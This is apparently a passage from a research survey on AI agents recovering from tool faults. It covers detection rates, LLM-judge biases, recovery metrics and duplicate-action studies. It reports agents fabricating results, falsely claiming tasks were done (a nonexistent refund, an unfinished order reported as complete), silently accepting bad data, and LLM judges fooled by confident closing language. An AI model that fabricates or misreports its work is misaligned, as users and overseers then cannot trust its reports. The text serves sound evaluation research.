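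The models noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs. To count as noticing, an agent had to remark on the problem and act on it, but it often did something other than call the source tool again. When agents that noticed did call it again, 65.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 38.7% when they didn't.

Some agents obtained the right value but then failed to use it correctly. In one run, the planted error shifted the start and end times of a live stream by 140 seconds. A later call failed because an identifier was missing, so the agent rebuilt its request and got the correct times in the process. It fetched the right viewer comments, but then made up a ten-minute window for the opening stage and picked the wrong final comment. A tester who checked only the rebuilt request would have recorded a repair. The agent blamed the missing identifier, so it apparently corrected the times without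 noticing they were wrong.

The success rates in this study depend heavily on the judge. With a language model as judge, agents completed 28% to 40% of tasks with the wrong value and 72% to 83% with the correct one. When people labeled a sample of 100 runs, they passed 89 by majority vote, while the language model passed 69. Only 37 of the 100 runs contained a wrong value, so people must have passed at least 26 of those 37, or 70%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people accepted answers that broadly addressed the task, while the model passed only those with evidence for every important claim. The labels for noticing are more dependable, since people and software agreed on 87 of the 100 runs.

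### Detection and false alarms

Kraishan measured detection, change of course, recovery and extra steps separately in 1,920 runs. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and travel booking. The six models were a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of three families, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model did every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, which makes 1,440 runs. The other 480 runs tested an extra instruction on the two Claude models.

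Three of the faults were easy to notice: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth, a wrong value such as a number changed by 20% to 60%, was harder to notice. To score detection, a language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault. In runs without a fault, it read a call from the middle of the run.

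| Condition | Detection | Recovery | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not defined | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | +0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | +1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | +1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | +0.56 |

The 26.8% is a false-alarm rate. It covers 306 clean runs in which the call had succeeded, so the agent had no error message to react to. Subtracting it from the detection rates gives the share of runs in which the fault caused an extra complaint:

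- Loud faults: 91.3% − 26.8% = 64.5 percentage points
- Quiet faults: 58.8% − 26.8% = 32.0 percentage points

The raw figure suggests that agents catch most wrong values, but the fault accounts for extra complaints in only about a third of the runs. This is a low estimate of detection, because an agent that would have complained anyway may also have spotted the fault. If false alarms and real detections occur independently, then:

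observed rate = detection rate + (1 − detection rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the detection rate gives about 44% for quiet faults and 88% for loud ones.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.8% to 36.5%, and some of the alarms may be the judge's mistakes rather than the agents'. The 32.5-point gap between loud and quiet faults doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, which cancels out. Timing probably doesn't explain the gap either, since timeouts and wrong values usually occurred at the same step.

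Recovery in this study means that the environment ended in exactly the same state as in a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool is the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values can include runs in which the agent passed the error on to the user, because the check covers only the state of the environment. For example, if a passenger asks when her flight lands and the agent repeats the false time, the airline's records don't change and the run counts as a recovery.

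Agents recovered about as often in runs where they noticed a problem (55.6%) as in runs where they didn't (55.7%). But they almost always noticed a missing tool, which is hard to recover from, and often failed to notice wrong values, which usually left the state intact. Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery. The association weakened when Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, so the study doesn't establish that noticing caused the recoveries.

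### Reasoning models and instructions to check

Over 450 matched pairs of runs, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed course 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ significantly. The differences were largest for the Qwen pair, where the reasoning model noticed faults 16.6 points less often and changed course 17.8 points more often. The comparison covers only three pairs of fairly old models, so it can't establish a general rule about reasoning.

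The higher rate of changing course isn't necessarily an advantage, because Kraishan counts a change whenever the next action differs from the affected one in its tool or arguments. An agent that sensibly repeats a call after a timeout therefore gets no credit, while one that overlooks a wrong landing time and books the flight does, because booking is a different action from searching.

Kraishan also told the Claude pair to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, but neither increase was significant. Recovery and false alarms did not change. A short warning had improved detection in *Tools Fail*, but those models were judging a single result on request, whereas Kraishan's had to notice a problem while carrying out a longer task.

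Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger intervention, a separate step in which the agent considers whether to trust a result before using it. The three models they tested noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, but task success rose much less. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks. Better checking therefore doesn't guarantee better repair, which is a good reason to measure both.

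### Whether a silent repair is good enough

An agent can also finish a task correctly without mentioning that something went wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, measures how often this happens on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The experimenters took successful runs, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. They did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of change.

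Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong, so about 63% of the correct answers came without an acknowledgment (54.8 ÷ 87.5). GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71% to 78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually did not notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

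These silent successes probably have more than one cause. Some agents may have recognized the error and corrected it without comment. Others may have found the right fact in a later document without comparing it with the error, or drawn it from their training data, since HotpotQA is built from Wikipedia. A model can't get tomorrow's flight times from its training data, so the high success rate may not carry over to tasks like booking travel.

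Whether an agent's failure to mention an error matters depends on who needs the information. A passenger whose flight and taxi are both booked correctly loses little if the agent never mentions a mistake it has fully undone. She does need to know if the agent already gave her the wrong landing time, paid a fee to change the booking or sent the wrong itinerary to her husband, because correcting the booking doesn't undo any of those.

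The airline has more reason to want a report, because a search tool that returned one wrong landing time may return another to the next customer, whose agent may not catch it. An agent that takes over the task would also benefit from a report, because the false time is still in the context and isn't marked as false.

An agent arguably shouldn't tell a passenger about every slip it corrects, because she may stop paying attention. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to log every correction for the airline and tell the passenger only about errors that affected her. A benchmark can score the log and the message separately. SecondChance, for example, treats disclosure separately from repair.

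### When the agent makes up a result

Agents that fail to recover can still be honest about it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* sorts its 2,100 faulted runs into three outcomes. A run is correct if its answer matches the known result, fabricated if its answer asserts wrong or unsupported values, and an honest failure if the agent reports that the data was unavailable, states no result or gives no answer.

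| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at similar rates, but Haiku fabricated answers more than three times as often. Haiku gave a false answer in about half of its failures, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's.

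Which faults look worst also depends on whether a tester measures completed tasks or false reports. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents were correct in 6.6% of runs, failed honestly in 78.1% and fabricated in 15.3%. When a tool returned partial data, agents were correct more often, in 39.5% of runs, but they also fabricated more often, in 38.3%.

The fabrication category includes both figures with no source and figures that an agent computed correctly from incomplete data, such as a revenue total from half a table. The second kind is closer to misplaced trust than to invention. The study calls this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and bases later work on it. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once.

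This helps explain why an instruction against fabrication had limited effect. When the experimenters told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication after denied permissions fell from about 15% to 6%. Fabrication after partial data stayed about the same, at 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

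Removing written reasoning increased fabrication for every agent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less, because this test compared the same agent with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared separately trained models. Kraishan also scored detection from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as missing it.

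The experimenters built a monitor that catches some fabrications by looking for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculating simple totals. An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (of 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones). The final version combined the code checks with supervision by a stronger model and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. Fabrication fell proportionally less when the data was partial, from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

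### How far to trust a judge

Testers usually report agreement between two sets of labels as kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kraishan first asked the judge to distinguish agents that ignored a problem, acknowledged it, or noticed it and explained it away. Kappa between the judge and a human was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This was mainly because the judge often chose "explained away" where the human chose "acknowledged". Asking only whether the agent treated the result as a problem raised kappa to 0.69, with agreement on 85.9% of cases. That supports the large gap between loud and quiet faults, but small differences in detection are less certain.

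Judges agree more when they have a definite standard to compare with. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language models agreed with a kappa of 0.58 when sorting runs into behaviors such as drifting from the goal or retrying in a loop, and 0.91 when comparing final answers with the known correct results.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five language models as judges of customer-service runs without planted faults. Some agents had falsely claimed success, for instance by confirming a refund that the database didn't contain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs with confident closing language, whether or not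 the agent had done the work. Repair should therefore be scored from the stored state wherever possible, rather than from a judge's reading of the conversation.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a judge can appear to detect faults it can't see. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly, and an injector introduced one fault into each of 300 copies of its runs, such as a skipped eligibility check or a wrong refund amount. Four of the six fault types left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply.

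This judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulted runs of those four types, depending on the type. Its input was identical to the input from the clean run each time, so it could not have detected the faults. It tended to flag certain replies whether or not a fault was present. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund, so it also flagged most faults that the injector planted in such runs.

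Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate doesn't fully solve the problem. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 faulted runs with unchanged replies (54.5%) and 33 of 100 clean runs (33%). Subtracting gives 21.5 points, but the true figure is zero. The injector placed more of the faults in cases that the judge tended to flag anyway.

Mohammadi therefore compares each faulted run with the clean run it came from:

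paired discrimination = share of faulted runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

This gives the correct answer, zero, on the faults with unchanged replies. It also exposed the failure of a smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, which flagged 99% of the faulted runs and every clean one. When the larger judge was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults with unchanged replies and none of the 100 clean runs.

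Even this judge was poor at checking what the agent told the customer. In 50 runs, the injector added a false promise to the reply, such as a subscription cancellation that appeared nowhere in the run. The judge flagged only 9 of them, and 8 of those contained the same sentence about a voucher. A tester who wants to score fabrication should therefore test the judge on false statements, because a judge that checks steps well can still miss them.

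The same pairing works for an agent's detection rate. For each faulted run, the tester scores the corresponding call in a clean run of the same task by the same agent, then averages the differences in score. Kraishan's subtraction is less prone to this bias than Mohammadi's example because every condition used the same tasks. But about a quarter of the runs for two fault types were excluded because the fault never fired, so the loud and clean figures came from slightly different sets of tasks.

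### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Pairing removes false positives but doesn't restore the cases that a judge misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing. Let s be the share of true cases that the judge recognizes, and r the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. Then, on average:

judged rate = (s + r − 1) × true rate + (1 − r)

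Subtracting the rate in clean runs cancels the last term, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. The remaining difference is still too small by a factor of s + r − 1. If s is 0.9 and r is 0.7, a true difference of 50 points appears as 30. To estimate a single rate, the tester can rearrange the formula:

true rate = (judged rate + r − 1) ÷ (s + r − 1)

If this judge finds an acknowledgment in 60% of runs, the estimated true rate is 50%.

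The tester needs a sample of human-labeled runs to estimate s and r, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of both estimates in the confidence interval. The correction works badly when the judge is close to guessing, because s + r − 1 is then close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of s + r − 1, so halving s + r − 1 roughly quadruples the variance.

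The human labels should also cover every agent in the comparison. If one agent ends its messages more confidently than another, the judge may misjudge it more often, and a single correction applied to all agents would leave part of that bias in the ranking.

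## Separating recovery from general ability

The raw recovery rate is the share of all faulted runs in which the agent still completes the task. Even with a perfect judge, this rate partly measures general ability, because a stronger agent completes more tasks with or without a fault. It therefore gets a higher rate even if it is no better at dealing with errors.

### The conditional recovery rate

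The usual correction is to count only the tasks that the agent solved in a clean run. Let C mean that the agent solves a task in a clean run, and F that it solves the task in a faulted run. The law of total probability splits the raw recovery rate, P(F), into two parts:

P(F) = P(F given C) × P(C) + P(F given not C) × P(not C)

P(F given C) is the conditional recovery rate. The second product covers tasks that the agent solves only when there is a fault, perhaps by luck or because an error message makes it more careful. If there are no such tasks, the second product is zero and:

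conditional recovery rate = raw recovery rate ÷ clean success rate

The correction can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in a clean run | 90 | 60 |
| Tasks solved with the fault | 63 | 48 |
| Raw recovery rate | 63% | 48% |
| Conditional recovery rate | 70% | 80% |

An airline choosing between these agents should still prefer A, which serves more passengers even when the fault occurs. But B loses a smaller share of the tasks it can normally do, so a developer comparing how well the agents cope with the fault should look at the conditional rate.

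The simple division can be badly wrong if some tasks succeed only with the fault. B fails 40 tasks in clean runs, and all 40 could be among its 48 faulted successes. Its conditional rate would then be 8 out of 60, or 13%. By the same reasoning, A's rate could be anywhere from 59% to 70%. A tester therefore has to record which tasks succeeded in both runs, not just the two averages.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure robustness to faults as the ratio of the two averages. They cap the ratio at 1 because an agent can by chance do better with faults than without.

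### UndoBench and lost acknowledgments

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the conditional rate directly by pairing every faulted run with a clean run of the same task and random seed. Its main study concerns lost acknowledgments. For example, an agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only an error. If the agent or its harness sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

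The study used 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services. Two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, ran them in two harnesses with three recovery methods and 20 seeds, for a total of 2,880 pairs. A faulted run counted as a recovery only if the final state was correct and a log of all changes showed that none were missing or repeated.

| Measure | Runs | Rate |
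|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 2,406 of 2,880 | 83.54% |
| Raw recovery | 1,124 of 2,880 | 39.03% |
| Conditional recovery | 1,124 of 2,406 | 46.72% |

The same 1,124 recoveries appear in both of the lower rows, so whenever a run with the fault succeeded, its paired clean run did too. Limited ability explains some of the failures, but even when the clean run succeeded, more than half of the runs with the fault failed.

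Software handled the failed calls by a fixed rule, so these failures don't show that the models made poor decisions. Naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, had a conditional recovery rate of 42.77% and duplicated an action in 53.33% of its trials. A second method labeled each request with an idempotency key, which lets a service recognize a repeat and ignore it. This raised conditional recovery to 53.49%, but only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported the keys. A third method kept a local journal of calls but couldn't check whether a change had gone through, so it mostly retried too. Its conditional recovery rate was 43.89%.

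The outcome depended heavily on the service. On five workflows, naive retry duplicated the action every time. On three others, it recovered in every pair whose clean run succeeded. Setting the same network route twice, for example, does no harm.

Sah and colleagues then repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Clean success was 79.20%, but conditional recovery with naive retry was only 21.48%, so the gap is not limited to small models. When the researchers made all 12 services support idempotency keys, conditional recovery with keys rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates. The models and tasks were the same, so conditioning on clean success had controlled for general ability but not for the design of the tools.

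The researchers also injected the fault before or during the change in the four workflows that allowed all three placements. They added a method that checks the service before retrying. The table gives conditional recovery rates for the commercial models.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
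| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Retrying is safe if the interruption comes before the call has changed anything. If it comes after the change, checking first avoids most duplicates. An interruption halfway through is the hardest to recover from, because repeating the call also repeats the half that worked. In that case, checking was enough only in the cloud workflow, where the new version of the service was already in place and only the traffic had to move. In the workflow that used Git, a version-control program, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next command, so the software had to be able to remove the file as well as detect the problem.

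### When the agent chooses what to do

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied the same kind of fault but let the agent decide how to recover. The six strongest of nine recent models duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgment in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually read the record before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the six, yet with naive retry in *UndoBench* it produced duplicates in 65.62% of trials. The tasks differed, and Li asked the agents to make every action happen exactly once, which made the weaker and faster models more careful. Still, the difference in results suggests that the fixed retry rule caused many of the duplicates in *UndoBench*.

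Even careful agents failed when reading the record couldn't help. When the first request was still on its way, the record showed nothing, and the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, there was no error message to prompt a check, and the action was duplicated in 74% of runs.

Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. The choice of model accounted for 53% when an immediate check could reveal what had happened, but 8% when it couldn't. In the latter case, the design of the service accounted for 81%. Testers comparing agents should therefore use faults that an immediate check can reveal, because results from other faults mainly reflect differences between services.

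### Comparing agents on the same tasks

The conditional rate scores each agent on the tasks it solved without the fault, and a stronger agent's set usually includes harder ones. In the invented example, suppose that A solves all 60 of B's tasks and 30 harder ones. With the fault, A might solve 51 of the 60 shared tasks and 12 of the 30 harder ones, for the same total of 63. On the shared tasks, A then recovers 85% of the time and B 80%. B's conditional rate is higher overall only because the harder tasks count in A's rate and not in B's.

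Comparing agents only on tasks that both solve in clean runs separates recovery from general ability. When Sah and colleagues compared their two Llama models this way, the smaller one recovered more often, 54.17% to 44.50%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They also used shared cases to check the effect of fault timing. With naive retry, conditional recovery across all 12 workflows was 78.44% for faults before the change and 21.48% for lost acknowledgments. On the 743 cases that qualified under both conditions, the rates were 79.00% and 21.67%, so a difference in tasks didn't cause the gap.

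Comparing agents only on shared tasks also has a drawback, because adding a weak agent removes hard tasks for all of them. The tester then learns little about recovery on difficult work, where it may matter most. A good report gives the shared-task result together with each agent's clean, raw and conditional rates.

### Chance and repeated clean runs

Because agents are partly random, success in one clean run doesn't prove that an agent can reliably do the task. Suppose an agent succeeds at every task 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, and a fault does no harm. Of the tasks the agent solves in a clean run, it will solve only 80% in the faulted run. The conditional recovery rate is therefore 80%, and the fault appears to have caused the failures in the other 20%.

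This randomness is large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software tasks. Scores from single runs of the same agent on the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. A single clean run would therefore count as solvable many tasks that the agent usually fails. The variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random.

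The remedy is to repeat the clean runs:

1. Run every task without the fault at least twice.
2. Use one clean run to choose the tasks that count.
3. On those tasks, compare the success rate in the faulted runs with the rate in the other clean runs.

In the example, both rates are 80%, which correctly shows that the fault had no effect. If the faulted rate were 60%, the fault would have lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. The second clean run must be separate from the first, since the first succeeded on every chosen task by definition.

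Kraishan's data show how much the baseline matters. Two clean runs agreed 63.3% of the time overall, but the rate for individual models ranged from 41.7% (three of the six) to 84.4% (the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5). After a fault, Claude matched a clean run in 68.3% of trials, about 16 points below its own baseline. DeepSeek-V3 matched one in only 42.1%, but that was no lower than its baseline of 41.7%. The comparison is rough, because some runs dropped out when their fault never fired. DeepSeek-V3's clean runs also agreed so rarely that a fault could hardly lower the rate further.

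Runs can also agree because they share a failure. Because Kraishan's standard is the model's own clean run, a model that makes the same mistake in both runs counts as having recovered. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a comparison of three ways of continuing from a failed task. For one model, separate runs agreed 85.4% of the time on which way was best, but every agreement was a tie in which all three had failed, and the chosen way succeeded only 1.4% of the time.

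Little of the drop in *UndoBench* is due to chance. The Llama models succeeded in all 240 clean runs on eight of its 12 workflows, so if the faults had been harmless, conditional recovery on those workflows would have stayed close to 100%.

### Other ways to control for ability

A tester can tell the agent what went wrong and how to correct it, then see how much its completion rate improves. Suppose the booking agent completes 90% of clean runs, 50% of faulted runs unaided, and 75% of faulted runs when the tester tells it the true landing time and which bookings to correct. Of the 40 points it loses on faulted runs, it loses 25 because it doesn't find the error or work out the repair. It loses the other 15 even with full instructions, perhaps because the repair itself is difficult.

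An agent's recovery rate can depend heavily on how much help it gets. *REPOT* (2026) compares 11 recovery methods on 550 injected errors per model. With only an error message, a GPT model recovered 3.1% of the time and a Gemini model 20.7%. With every method that also supplied the last verified state and the legal next actions, recovery exceeded 30% for GPT and 70% for Gemini. The models could evidently continue from many of these errors when given that information.

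Another option is to run the same agent from the same point with and without a recovery step. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in simulated household tasks. They showed an agent an outdated observation, then split the run in two and gave one copy a fresh look at its surroundings. The agent's ability is the same in both copies, so it can't explain a difference in outcome. The average gain is the share of runs that the fresh look rescues minus the share that it ruins. A gain of 10 points could mean 10 rescues per 100 runs and no harm, or 40 rescues and 30 runs ruined, and distinguishing these cases requires paired runs.

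Matched models, such as Kraishan's pairs, are a weaker control because pairing removes many differences in training, but the two models can still differ in general ability.

With many agents, a tester can plot the faulted score against the clean score, fit a line, and see which agents lie above it. This method uses every task, including those that only some agents solve. But a line fitted to five or six agents is very uncertain, and the true relationship may be curved. Random error in the clean scores also flattens the line, which makes strong agents look better at recovery than they are.

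### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose that a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditional recovery rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard approximation is:

runs per agent = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 70% and 80%, this gives 291 runs per agent. Only runs of tasks that the agent solves without the fault count, so agent B, whose clean success rate is 60%, needs about 485 tasks. If the fault fires in only three-quarters of runs, agent B needs about 650 tasks. Detecting a difference between 70% and 75% takes about 1,250 qualifying runs per agent. Few of the studies described so far have that many separate tasks.

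Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. If the two agents' outcomes differ on 20% of shared tasks, about 155 shared tasks are enough to detect the same 10-point gap. The usual test is McNemar's, which counts only the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) applies it to 80 workflows that each model attempts with and without an added warning.

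Repeating the same tasks many times is a poor substitute for more tasks. Runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra run adds less information than a run of a new task. A common correction is:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (identical). *UndoBench* has 960 pairs per recovery method, or 80 per workflow. If ρ were 0.5, these would provide about as much information as 24 independent pairs, and adding more seeds could not raise that number above 24.

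Many studies ignore this and overstate their precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%.

A tester can also allow for clustering by resampling whole tasks. The tester draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all runs of each drawn task together, recalculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. When Sah and colleagues did this, the 10.72-point advantage of idempotency keys over naive retry had a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 24.23 points, even with 960 pairs per method. That interval may still be too narrow. Li, who also had 12 groups of tasks, rejected resampling because it understates uncertainty with so few groups, and used effective sample sizes instead.

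### Whether recovery is a separate skill

Some researchers see recovery as a skill that general progress doesn't automatically improve. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable agent can be unreliable and that a weaker one can be reliable within its limits. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. But their overall score also includes measures such as consistency between runs and how well an agent's confidence matches its success. Most of the models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults, and robustness generally improved with model size, so the study is weak evidence that recovery in particular lags behind.

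Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, also argue that recovery does not depend only on scale. They tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but they measured recovery as the share of runs that succeed, which, like any raw rate, also reflects general ability. Zhu and colleagues address scale more directly. They report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than basic task execution does. Models also rank differently on Recovery-Bench, which starts them from failed attempts, than they do when starting fresh.

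The opposing view is that recovery is ordinary ability under harder conditions. An agent that repairs a booking has to read records, compare dates and plan steps, just as it does when making one. Li's results partly support this view, since the stronger models caused far fewer duplicates after a lost acknowledgment.

Yet ability alone can't explain all the evidence, because models sometimes fail to recover from an error even when they can do the work required. When the first request had not gone through and resending it was correct, each of the nine models Li tested completed at least 93% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Astra completed all of them. But on faults that an immediate check could resolve, GPT-5.4 mini duplicated the action in 21% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Similarly, the models Tsui tested corrected errors in a user's message but left the same errors alone in their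 own replies.

Recovery is probably not one skill but a set of habits that partly depend on general ability, such as checking before a retry or stopping when the outcome is unknown. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both avoided every duplicate on the faults that a check could resolve. But when the first request was still on its way, GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. A single score across all faults would not show which of these habits an agent has.

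## How injected errors differ from the agent's own

A recovery rate measured with planted errors predicts how an agent will behave in deployment only if the agent handles its own mistakes the same way, which it may not.

Suppose the airline lists the late flight as "11:20–15:20", and the agent mistakes the departure time, 11:20, for the landing time and books the flight. This is the agent's own error. The itinerary uses the same layout, so when the agent fetches it, it may misread the times again and conclude that the booking is correct. If another agent takes over after the booking, it inherits a borrowed error, and it may read the times correctly. Own and borrowed errors are both natural, meaning that an agent made them while trying to do the task. With an injected error, the tester changes the landing time in the search results, and the itinerary then shows a different time from the one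 the agent saw when booking.

### Why own errors may be harder to catch

The cause of an agent's own error is often still present when the agent gets a chance to correct it. He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PIVOTOPD* using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an egg and heating it. A program computes the shortest way to finish the task from any state. An action is a "pivotal mistake" if it lengthens that shortest way or makes the task impossible. The model Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of the failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. The researchers replayed those 72 runs several times under different conditions.

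| What happened at or after the first pivotal mistake | Success |
|---|---|
| The mistake stood and the model continued | 8.2% |
| The model chose again at the point of the mistake | 6.9% |
| The correct action replaced the mistake | 59.0% |
| The mistake stood, but the next two actions were correct | 58.3% |

Letting the model choose again did not help, so it would usually have made the same choice or another bad one. But two correct actions after the mistake worked about as well as preventing it, so most of the damage was repairable. The model saw only the last five turns of its history, which may have made its mistakes harder to find.

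An agent's own error is also consistent with the steps around it. Earlier reasoning led to the error and later steps build on it, so nothing looks out of place when the agent rereads its work. Often there is no error message either. In one example from Dokme and colleagues, an agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line, and the tool reports success because the call was valid.

An injected error may stand out more to an agent than its own errors do, since some models recognize text they did not write. Histories with natural errors don't fully avoid this problem, because researchers edit them too. In the two largest collections of natural errors by computer-using agents, experts repaired any unrelated mistakes that came before the error under study. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also had to convert each history into the format of the agent that would continue it, which they list as a limitation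 in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*.

Injected errors aren't always easier, though. A tester can corrupt a value that the agent can't check, like the molecular energies in the chemistry test, whereas an agent that misreads a flight time still has the right time in its context.

### What natural errors look like

Most errors that agents make on their own in long computer tasks are bad decisions rather than failed actions. For their benchmark CUA-Recovery, Hu and colleagues had people label 619 failed runs by six agents. Planning and perception caused 57.3% of the failures, ending the task wrongly caused 23.5%, and faulty execution, such as a misplaced click, caused 19.1%. For example, agents chose records from the wrong year, misread a quantity and then ordered it, or created events in the wrong calendar program.

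Execution errors make up an estimated 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors, and 84.3% of those in AgentNet, where the errors come from people demonstrating tasks. Agents make execution errors least often, but a test that copied the mix in either set would consist mostly of them.

Natural errors also stay hidden for a long time. The median delay before an error became explicit was 17 steps, and 60% of the errors that became explicit did so only at the final step. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

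An agent's own errors often come early. In tests of three Qwen3 models by He and colleagues, the first pivotal mistake came at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30, and the models then spent 18 to 21 more turns on average without recovering. But 41% of the failed runs contained no pivotal mistake. The agent never moved further from the goal in those runs and failed because it ran out of turns.

### Resuming an agent's own failures

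CUA-Recovery is the most direct test of whether agents recover from their own errors. Hu and colleagues joined desktop tasks into longer workflows, in which one task's output becomes another's input, and computed the correct value at every step. They compared each failed run with these values to find the action that caused the failure. They then restored the computer to its state at that action or up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue with its own history and no warning about the error. The test set has 2,250 such states from 100 workflows.

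The table gives the range of results across the six restart points. An agent completes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | Completed from a clean start | Noticed its error | Completed after its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16–32% | 19–26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 19–44% | 0–8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 8–19% | 7–23% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 22–33% | 2–6% |
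| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14–26% | 0–1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14–26% | 0–1% |

The errors don't account for the whole drop, because the clean-start figures come from the original, shorter tasks. The typical workflow combines three of those tasks, and the agents had already failed the ones in the test.

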